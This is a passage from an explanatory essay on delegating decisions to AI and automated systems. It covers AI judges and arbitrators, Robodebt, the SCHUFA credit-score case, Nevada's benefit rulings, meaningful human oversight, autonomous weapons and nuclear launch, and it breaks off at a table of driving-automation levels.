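The EU's AI Act takes a similar position in recital 61, part of its explanatory introduction. AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The sentence has no exception for accurate systems, so it reads like a claim that judging can't be delegated. But a recital doesn't create a legal duty by itself, and the binding articles don't expressly prohibit an AI judge. They classify AI that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk, so it must meet the oversight requirements of Article 14.

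Sir Geoffrey Vos, who became head of civil justice in England and Wales in 2021, has been more open to machine decisions. In a 2023 speech, he suggested that AI might take some decisions, at first very minor ones, as long as the parties knew which decisions a machine had made and could always appeal to a human judge. He thought public confidence would set the limit, and that people were unlikely ever to let machines decide some matters, such as the welfare of children. In later speeches he has encouraged lawyers to discuss which decisions only humans should make.

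The Colombian court treats human judgment as part of what makes a trial fair. For Vos, the boundary depends on what people will accept, and it could move if they came to trust machines. In the United States, Chief Justice John Roberts set no rule but predicted in 2023 that "human judges will be around for a while", as quoted in Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*.

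Vos's proposed right of appeal to a human judge deserves more attention than it gets. It would let machines decide thousands of routine cases while humans kept the final say, including on new points of law. It would work badly if appeals were expensive or if the appeal judges simply confirmed the machine's decisions.

### Consent to an AI arbitrator

Volokh pointed out that arbitration is the easiest place to try an AI judge because the parties agree to it. They choose a private decision-maker, and courts then enforce the decision, called an award.

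In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers arbitrations, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need only written evidence. Both sides must agree to use it. The system summarises their claims, lets them correct its summary, and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. The AAA's head, Bridget McCormack, was previously chief justice of Michigan. According to Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, her job there included reviewing complaints that lower-court judges had failed to consider key evidence. Letting the parties correct the summary addresses that complaint, and it resembles the hearings that made AI judges seem fairer to Chen's participants.

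When both sides agree to let an AI system arbitrate, their consent removes most of the objection about legitimacy. Two builders who disagree about a bill can settle it however they like, even by tossing a coin, so it is hard to see why they shouldn't be allowed to use an AI system that would read the documents. Reliability is still a serious concern, because they might choose a bad system, and American courts generally can't overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong.

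The consent has to be real, however. Many consumers and employees accept arbitration in standard terms they have never read, and can't refuse without giving up the product or the job. If those terms named an AI arbitrator, the company would be choosing for both sides. Volokh suggests that a consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and approve an AI arbitrator that decided them acceptably. That would protect well against bias, but it wouldn't show that any particular customer had agreed to an AI arbitrator.

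People also have to know what they are agreeing to. In 2025, a man who had lost an arbitration against the games company Valve asked a federal court to throw out the award, alleging that the arbitrator had used AI to write it. Someone who agrees to a human arbitrator but is given a chatbot without being told has a complaint even if the award is correct. Users of the AAA's system have likewise agreed to an award that a human reviews, and they would not be getting that if the review became nominal.

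Some countries limit what the parties to an arbitration can agree to. French law allows only natural persons to act as arbitrators in domestic cases, just as it allows only voters to act as proxies in elections. Keeping power among citizens matters much less in a private dispute, such as one over a builder's bill, than in an election.

The parties' consent is also not enough when a dispute affects someone else. Separated parents might agree to let an AI system decide where their daughter should live, and save a lot of money and distress. A court would still have to consider what was best for her, because she never agreed and her parents can't waive her interests.

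## Benefit and credit decisions where the required human only signs

People who claim unemployment benefit can't choose who decides their claims, unlike two builders who can refuse to let an AI system arbitrate their dispute. Governments and lenders often reassure people that a human is involved in such decisions, but this gives little protection if the human only signs. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of a government removing the human altogether, although its first year suggests that keeping one would not have been enough.

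### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how, between July 2015 and November 2019, the government looked for overpayments. The government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period it covered, and compared each fortnight's average with what the person had reported at the time.

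Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. In January she stops working to study, claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight, and correctly reports that she earns nothing. Her earnings for the year are 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The system treats her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight she was on the benefit.

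If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $400 a fortnight, a fortnightly income of $1,000 reduces it by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $400) = $300. Over 13 fortnights, the system calculates a debt of $3,900, although the recipient owes nothing.

Much the same thing happened to Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful. Her income varied over the year, as most recipients' incomes did. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports an analysis of government data on benefit recipients who had some income. Fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, and the share was no higher than about 10% in any group.

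### From caseworkers to automatic letters

The government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. In *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, acting Commonwealth Ombudsman Glenn (2017) reports that these comparisons found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most suspicious, and could require employers to hand over pay records.

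Staff began applying the new method by hand in July 2015 and worked through about 100,000 cases. Software took over fully in September 2016. The department planned 783,000 reviews for that financial year, about 39 times as many as under the old process.

The software sent people notices of the discrepancy, with a request to confirm or correct their income online. The department stopped asking employers for records, so people had to find their own payslips, sometimes from several years earlier. If they didn't reply, or left gaps, the software used the averages. One former student received a debt notice for $4,386.09, and a collection agency demanded immediate payment. When an official finally reassessed her case by hand, the debt fell to $507.55.

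Glenn found that about a fifth of the people the department contacted turned out to have no debt, much as under the old process. At that rate, contacting 783,000 people instead of 20,000 meant contacting about 157,000 people with no debt instead of 4,000, and most of them now had to prove they owed nothing themselves. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the later public inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

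The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

### Failures of accuracy and of authority

Averaging was inaccurate because it assigned people incomes they didn't have. Software that used each person's actual fortnightly pay would have fixed that, and Glenn accepted that the system calculated debts correctly when people entered the right figures.

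The scheme also had no legal authority to demand money based on an average alone, because the law required the department to use actual fortnightly income. The original debts were unlawful even for people who did owe the government money. The 2026 settlement has a category for people whose debts officials later recalculated properly and found to be at least as large as the amount collected. These people can claim compensation if they show that the demand caused them a loss.

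This second failure passes the perfect-system test, since a department can't collect money without a legal basis even if its guess is right. But the department itself lacked the authority. A caseworker who averaged by hand in 2015 lacked it too, and parliament could have supplied it by changing the law. So Robodebt is not good evidence that a human must decide whether someone was overpaid.

A smaller part of the scheme, the 10% recovery fee, comes closer to needing a person. The department had to add the fee unless the debtor had a reasonable excuse for misreporting her income. The software added it automatically when a debtor didn't respond, even though she might never have received the letter. Deciding whether an excuse is reasonable takes more judgment than calculating a debt, although a good language model might now do it well.

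### Who answered for Robodebt

The government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, which reported in July 2023. The Federal Court of Australia quotes its main findings about ministers. In 2014, government lawyers had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, that the plan would need new legislation. Within weeks, the proposal for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.

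The commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he didn't ask why the advice had changed. It found that another minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Both men rejected these findings.

Morrison's failure preceded the software. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's view that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, which is surely right about the scale of the harm. But many people in the departments knew of the problems. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests they likely trusted the system anyway in part because people find uncertainty hard to tolerate. That may explain the behaviour of some junior staff, but the pressure to find savings that the commission described better explains the behaviour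 of senior officials who had seen the legal advice.

Establishing what officials knew also took a long time. In 2021, the judge who approved the first settlement, of A$112 million, saw little evidence that anyone had known the scheme was unlawful. The commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the government had not disclosed in that case. In June 2026, the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. It covers a new claim that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, but no court has tried that claim.

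A minister can answer for a system only if outsiders can find out what it does. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended three measures that don't require a human to decide each case: a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, publication of the rules and algorithms behind them, and a body to audit them.

### A score that settles the loan

A lender can keep a human in the process and still leave the decision to a machine. The leading European case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually name it after SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay a loan. The score is based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved.

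A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights. It said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

If SCHUFA was right, nobody had to explain the refusal to the applicant. SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything, and the lender could say it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case pointed out this gap in the protection that Article 22 of the GDPR is supposed to give.

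The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, the National Law Review reports. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the CJEU relied on the German court's account that lenders refused almost every applicant with a low score.

This is a sensible way to treat nominal review because it depends on what settles the outcome, not on who signs the letter. But it is unclear what counts as "strongly". Suppose a loan officer refuses 95% of applicants with low scores. She could reach that rate by following the score without thinking, or by reading every application carefully and finding that most of these applicants can't afford the loan.

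### Decisions that German officials may automate

Under Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, a public authority may fully automate a decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An official has discretion when the law lets her choose between outcomes, such as whether to close a noisy bar. She has a margin of assessment when the law leaves it to her to judge whether an open-ended standard is met, such as whether a candidate suits a post.

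Robodebt would have failed the first condition, because no law permitted it. It might well have met the second, since calculating an overpayment is arithmetic. A rule like section 35a would have stopped the scheme only by requiring the government to ask parliament first, which Morrison's department had said was necessary.

Section 35a doesn't cover most German welfare payments. Taxes and social benefits have their own, looser rules, which allow full automation unless something about the case requires an official.

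Accountability is a stronger reason than reliability to exclude discretion from full automation. When parliament grants discretion, it entrusts a choice to an official who can be held to account. The reliability argument, which is the most obvious one, is that software applies fixed rules and can't respond to unusual circumstances, but language models have weakened it a lot since 2017. The section protects the official's choice poorly, though, because it restricts only full automation, so a machine can still draft a discretionary decision if an official signs it at the end.

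### Nevada's five-minute rulings

In 2024, Nevada's employment department hired Google to build a system that helps decide appeals from people refused unemployment benefits. After a hearing before an official called a referee, the system drafts a ruling from the transcript and documents, and the referee checks and signs it. Officials hoped to cut the time spent on each ruling from about three hours to as little as five minutes, and promised that no ruling would go out without human review.

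Much of the three hours may be spent typing, so the time saved doesn't prove that the review is nominal. That depends on when the referee makes up her mind. If she listened to the claimant and had reached a view by the end of the hearing, she has made the decision herself, and five minutes may be enough to check that the draft gives her result and her reasons.

If the referee waits for the draft ruling before forming a view, the system has probably decided the case. Most people can read about 1,200 words in five minutes, which is enough for a short ruling, but an hour of speech produces a transcript of roughly 9,000 words. A referee who no longer remembers the hearing well can't check the draft against the transcript in five minutes, so she can catch clumsy writing but not a false statement about why the claimant lost her job. Nevada's courts generally accept the agency's findings of fact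 if some evidence supports them, so a mistake the referee misses may be hard to correct later.

The department could settle the matter by having referees record the result and the main finding of fact right after the hearing, before they see a draft. This would take a few minutes and keep most of the saving.

### What 41 oversight policies assume

Many governments rely on a human check of this kind. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the word precisely.

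The first of Green's two criticisms is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, largely because of automation bias. A reviewer may miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow wrong advice even when the evidence in front of her contradicts it. For example, London police using live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations of a system's output, which many policies recommend, can make people trust wrong outputs more. Reviewers also often replace correct outputs with wrong ones.

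The second criticism is that these policies make bad systems acceptable and shift the blame to junior staff. When police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The people who chose that system were surely more responsible than the detective who trusted it.

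Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, show evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval. This is a good proposal, and it would have made Robodebt awkward to defend, since the department would have had to describe averaging in public. But his first criticism is a little too sweeping. Green himself mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors in a tool that scores the risk to children. It probably helped that they could read the reports about each family. Much of the other evidence comes from people who had little information besides the system's output.

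### When a human only appears to decide

In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) look at the same problem from the claimant's side. They count a human as in the loop only if she has some meaningful influence over particular cases, which is stricter than Baum and Laux's causal definition. They ask separately whether a human appears to be in the loop.

Often the human or machine that appears to be in control really is, as with an ordinary judge or an obviously automatic lottery. In "faux automation", a person secretly does work that seems automatic, such as steering a delivery robot from an office. "Skeuomorphic humanity" is the reverse: a human seems to be involved, but a machine has full control. The name comes from "skeuomorph", a design that imitates an older one, like a plastic chair with a printed wood grain. A good example of skeuomorphic humanity would be a ruling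 that a machine produced and a referee signed without thinking about it.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that such a mismatch harms the people concerned, who can't tell what they are dealing with and so lose a real chance to contest the decision. It also harms public debate, because citizens can't decide whether to automate something if they don't know it is already automated.

Both harms would remain even if the system never made a mistake, since the agency would still have misled the claimant about who read her file. But a letter saying that a machine decided would fix this as well as a real review would. The objection to misleading her therefore doesn't show that a human has to decide. Agencies have a reason to pretend that a human decided. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, people thought AI decisions were much fairer when a judge signed them, even if the judge barely looked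 at them.

### What a real review needs

A reviewer first needs information that the system's output doesn't contain. The official who cut the student's debt to $507.55 had payslips and other evidence from her. A loan officer who sees only a SCHUFA score, without the factors behind it, has nothing to check it against.

Reviewers also need enough time to use that information. Robodebt could reach 783,000 people a year only because nobody looked into most cases. To investigate them all as thoroughly as before, the department would have needed roughly 39 times as many staff for the job. If it couldn't afford them, the honest choice was to investigate fewer people.

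The reviewer must be able to refuse the AI's recommendation, and in practice this depends on how much harder refusing is than agreeing. Some agencies make staff justify every override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, but ask for nothing when staff agree. That may prevent careless overrides, but it also gives a tired caseworker with forty files left a reason to agree. Asking for a one-sentence reason for overrides and agreements alike, or for a random sample of both, would remove most of this bias.

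Finally, the reviewer should form a view before she sees the AI's output. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they first had to make a preliminary decision. The Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT also formed a view first. A reviewer who does this may then ignore the AI, but that matters less if her job is to find disagreements and a second person looks at the cases where she and the system differ. This method uses up much of the time that automation saves, so an agency might apply it to all of the most serious claims but only a sample of routine ones.

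### Testing the reviewer with known errors

Agencies often defend their human reviewers by citing how often they agree with the system, and critics use the same figure against them. Some of the guidance in Green's survey treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the decisions are really automated. But agreement can be high because the system is accurate or because the reviewer is inattentive, and the rate doesn't show which.

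Suppose two benefits offices each review 1,000 drafts, and neither reviewer changes a correct draft. Office A has a good system and a reviewer who catches 90% of its errors. Office B has a much worse system and a reviewer who catches 10%.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong drafts the reviewer corrects | 9 | 9 |
| Agreement rate | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Wrong decisions sent out | 1 | 81 |

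Someone who saw only the agreement rates would think the offices equally good, although Office B sends out 81 times as many wrong decisions.

An agency can tell the two offices apart by planting errors. It takes 50 files with known answers, attaches a wrong draft decision to each, and mixes them in with the reviewer's ordinary work. The reviewer should catch about 45 of the errors in Office A and about 5 in Office B. Airports test their security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

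The result also gives an estimate of how often the system is wrong. If a reviewer corrects 9 real errors and catches a share *c* of the planted ones, the system probably made about 9 ÷ *c* errors. This gives 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 errors in Office A and 9 ÷ 0.1 = 90 in Office B. The second figure is rough, because a reviewer who catches 5 of 50 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 4% to 21%, which would mean between about 40 and 200 errors. But it is enough to show that Office B has a serious problem.

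The test works only if the planted errors resemble real ones. A reviewer may notice a letter with the wrong name on it but miss an income that is wrong by a few hundred dollars, so crude errors would overstate how well she catches errors in real cases. The agency should plant some correct drafts too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. It must also stop the planted letters before they reach anyone.

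A test with planted errors would not have exposed Robodebt if the department had written the answers, because a caseworker who averaged incomes as instructed would have scored full marks. Australia's administrative tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases while the scheme was running, but it didn't publish those first-level decisions, and the department carried on. The answers therefore have to come from someone who can say that the rule itself is wrong and whom the department can't ignore.

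## Lethal force and nuclear launch

A government can't undo a killing the way it can refund a debt it wrongly claimed. People who would let software calculate a benefit often refuse to let it choose whom to shoot. They tend to raise three objections together: the weapon will hit the wrong people, nobody will be responsible when it does, and being killed by a machine's decision violates a person's dignity. Only the dignity objection would clearly still apply to a perfect system.

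Lethal autonomous weapons are systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention, according to GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the United Nations (UN) expert group that discusses them. A drone that flies to a valley and attacks any tank it recognises fits this description, unlike one that a pilot steers by video.

### Whether machines could obey the laws of war

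The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. They also forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A soldier who sees a figure in a doorway may shoot because waiting could get him killed, but a robot can wait until it sees a gun, because losing the robot costs only money. Robots also don't panic or want revenge. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect.

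People under stress also tend to see what they expect to see. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the plane was diving towards them, although the ship's computer had recorded it climbing.

Arkin would give each robot an "ethical governor", a component that checks every planned attack against the rules and blocks any that would break them. He did not think the technology was ready, and he has supported a moratorium until it is.

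Arkin is right to compare robots with actual soldiers instead of ideal ones. But the governor can block an attack on a civilian only if it correctly identifies her as one, which is hard when fighters wear ordinary clothes, as they have in many recent wars. The enemy also has an incentive to fool the system. And a software fault could appear in ten thousand drones at once, so it could do harm in many more places than one soldier's misjudgment.

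These are good reasons to distrust the weapons that armies can buy now, but they all concern errors, so they fail the perfect-system test almost by definition. The rule about excessive harm is a partial exception. Two experienced commanders may disagree about whether destroying a radar station is worth the likely deaths of five people next door, and there is no known correct answer to check them against. As in Cox's hard court cases, it is then unclear what it would mean for a system to be as accurate as the best human.

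### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they could predict and control what it would do. A machine that keeps learning may do things neither could have predicted. It then seems unfair to blame either of them, and pointless to blame the machine.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the system would sometimes choose badly, the officer who launched the aircraft didn't choose this target, and nobody can meaningfully punish an aircraft. Sparrow thinks armies can fight justly only if someone can answer for the deaths they cause, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical.

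The usual reply is that the officer is responsible for launching a weapon whose behaviour she couldn't predict. We would blame her for firing a missile she knew might veer off course, even though she didn't choose where it landed. This seems right morally, but war crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so an officer who was merely careless might escape conviction. Legislatures could close much of this legal gap by making it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon recklessly.

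Gaps in accountability also occur when humans control the weapons. In October 2015 the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody, because it found that none of them had meant to hit a hospital.

Responsibility is still central to campaigners' case. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that wants a treaty on these weapons, told UN delegates in March that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. But a gap in responsibility arises only when a weapon does something wrong that nobody intended, which a weapon that made no errors would never do. So this objection also depends on errors, though less obviously. It would apply to an error-free weapon only if someone had to answer for lawful killings too, but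 even then the officer who sent the weapon after an enemy unit could do so.

### Dying by a machine's decision

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, made the best-known version of the dignity objection while he was the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings. In a 2013 report he called on states to pause the development of autonomous weapons, and he expanded the argument in later articles. He thought nobody should be killed unless another person has considered whether it is necessary. A machine that matches a man's shape and movements to a stored pattern treats him as a set of data, and he cannot appeal to anyone's humanity. Heyns thought this would be wrong even if the machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Susienka's argument about judges is similar, but here the consequences for the person are worse.

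Existing weapons are the biggest problem for this argument. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates twenty kilometres away knows nothing about the individuals there. A soldier killed by a shell had no chance to plead with anyone, yet few people think shells violate his dignity in a way that rifles don't.

Heyns could reply that a human at least decided that this place was worth attacking at this time. But a commander who sends drones to destroy any tanks they find in one valley over the next hour has decided almost as much. The objection is more convincing against a weapon that searches for people over a large area for days. Even then, a soldier who shoots out of hatred may show his victim no more respect than a machine that feels nothing.

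Mercy may be a better basis for the objection. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because the man looked too much like a fellow creature. The man was a lawful target, so a weapon that applied the law perfectly could have killed him. An army could program its weapons to spare some lawful targets, but it would have little military reason to.

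Soldiers can also refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building as the plotters wanted. A government with enough autonomous weapons wouldn't need such officers. This seems a stronger permanent objection to autonomous weapons than dignity, because the danger grows as the weapons improve. However, it mostly concerns force against a government's own people, and it is a reason to keep many humans in the armed forces, which doesn't require a human to approve every shot.

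### What meaningful human control requires

Many campaigners and governments call for *meaningful human control*, a phrase the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. It has no agreed definition, but most accounts include similar requirements. The person using the weapon must know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge whether an attack is lawful. She must also be able to predict roughly what the weapon will do there. Stop Killer Robots treats an adequate understanding of the weapon's effects in context as a key component of control. She should limit what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and be able to stop it if circumstances change.

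Requiring a human to approve each attack doesn't guarantee careful review. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean roughly 3,700 people on a list of that length. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, a human approved every strike but barely reviewed the target.

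In the United States, by contrast, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive, issued in 2012 and substantially revised in 2023, does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing when and where to release a weapon, and then let it find its own targets. The directive's other protections include realistic testing and, for most new autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use.

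These rules may soon change. President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update of the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September, according to 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua based on Washington Post coverage.

### Missiles that arrive too fast

Both standards are hard to meet when people have too little time to decide. Suppose a missile flying at 700 metres a second comes over the horizon 28 kilometres from a ship. It will hit in 40 seconds. An officer might just manage to approve one interception in that time, but not ten at once. If the missile comes within range of the ship's last defence, a gun that reaches about two kilometres, the officer has less than three seconds. Navies therefore let such guns find and shoot at missiles automatically in dangerous waters.

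A strict reading of meaningful human control would forbid the automatic guns that defend ships, because nobody judges each shot. Hardly anyone wants that, since the guns fire at missiles and a ship without them may be sunk. The American directive exempts systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks from senior review if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people.

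An operator's supervision may achieve little. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

The most sensible answer is that people can exercise control in advance if they set tight enough limits. A ship's gun that fires only at fast approaching objects, and only while switched on, leaves little for a human to judge. But governments could use the same reasoning to defend a drone that hunts "enemy vehicles" over a city all day. According to a United Nations transcript, when Turkey accepted the UN group's wording on human control in September 2026, it stated its view that control needn't be constant or direct, and that commanders can authorise functions such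 as self-protection beforehand.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the laws of war, has proposed a clearer boundary. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and let the rest attack only things that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). This would allow the ship's gun and perhaps the drone that attacks tanks, but not a drone that attacks a farmhouse because fighters seem to be using it.

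### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The convention's 128 parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

On 4 September 2026, the expert group adopted a list of elements for a possible agreement. The August draft had required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which ICRC (2026) supported as a way to prevent indiscriminate attacks. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats removed the references to predictable and reliable operation, as 谭 reports. They also removed a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The final text still calls for "control and human judgment". Greece preferred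 the earlier "human judgment and control" but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, a United Nations transcript shows.

At the November review conference in Geneva, a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" or the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had disappeared from the text by 3:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). States agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide later whether it should be binding, and any state can veto that decision too.

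The outcome reflects the consensus rule more than opinion among governments. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it (JURIST, 2026, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*). Many of these states want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, so the figure doesn't measure support for a complete ban.

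Their main legal argument is that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting. Austria also insists that humans must always be in control, while the campaigners rely more on responsibility and want to prohibit systems that target people. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia's case is closer to Arkin's. It told a preparatory meeting in September that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm and that existing law is enough, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide its form.

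Russia's argument is hard to reconcile with the changes it had just made to the text. Anyone who expects accurate weapons to spare civilians should welcome a requirement that those weapons work predictably and reliably.

### Nuclear launch

People who disagree about drones can still agree that a human should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The risk of error, the fact that a mistaken launch cannot be undone, and the question of who has the authority to launch are all reasons to leave the decision to a human.

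On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. He was right; the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

A modern system might not make that mistake, but it would be very hard to show that it was reliable enough. No country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so there are no examples to test a system on, and simulations include only the situations their designers thought of. A mistaken launch might also leave nobody to correct the system, whereas a lender that discovers it refused the wrong people can change its software.

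Even if we knew that a system would never mistake a false alarm for an attack, someone would still have to decide whether to retaliate. Killing millions of people in the attacking country might save nobody, and better sensors can't settle whether to do it. In the United States that decision belongs to the president, whom the Constitution makes commander-in-chief. Requiring only that "a human" decide would be too weak, as it would be for voting, because a general has no more right than a computer to start a nuclear war on his own.

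In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider an automated system for ordering retaliation. They worried that faster missiles would leave a president too little time to respond, and that an enemy who expected no response would be harder to deter. This resembles the problem of the ship's gun, but the president of a country with nuclear submarines can wait, because the submarines can survive a first strike.

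Leaders can also give orders in advance. Each British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A president could in theory leave similar instructions to a machine, which would answer part of the objection about authority. But a submarine commander can check whether the situation matches what the letter assumed and hesitate if it doesn't, whereas the machine would have to judge this correctly the first time.

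In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the American government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. On 16 November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this affirmation in their published accounts of the meeting. It was a political statement, not a treaty, and it gave neither country a way to check what the other was doing.

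Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, but their talks produced less in writing than the Lima meeting did. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that, according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase broad enough to cover almost anything. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, so the sentence from Lima still seems to be the two countries' clearest published commitment on nuclear launch.

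Even that sentence covers only the decision itself. Military planners could still use AI to judge whether an attack is under way and to recommend a response. A president who has ten minutes and sees only the system's conclusion would be in much the same position as the Patriot crew. Petrov doubted the warning because he had his own idea of what a real attack would look like. A commitment to human control is therefore much more useful if leaders also have independent evidence and forces that can wait to launch.

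## Driverless cars

Hardly anyone thinks that a human must decide when a car brakes, even though a driver braking for a stopped lorry has far less time than a president facing a missile attack. Passengers and pedestrians mostly want the car not to hit anything. Driving is probably the clearest example of a task that needs human oversight only where the software is unreliable.

### Levels of automation

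The *operational design domain* of a driving system is the set of conditions it is meant to work in, such as road types, speeds and weather. The system's maker defines the domain, and in some places a regulator has to approve it. A robotaxi's domain might include the streets of Phoenix by day and night, but not a mountain road in snow.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into levels according to what the human still has to do.

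| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | At most helps with steering or speed | Drives |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly and takes over when needed |
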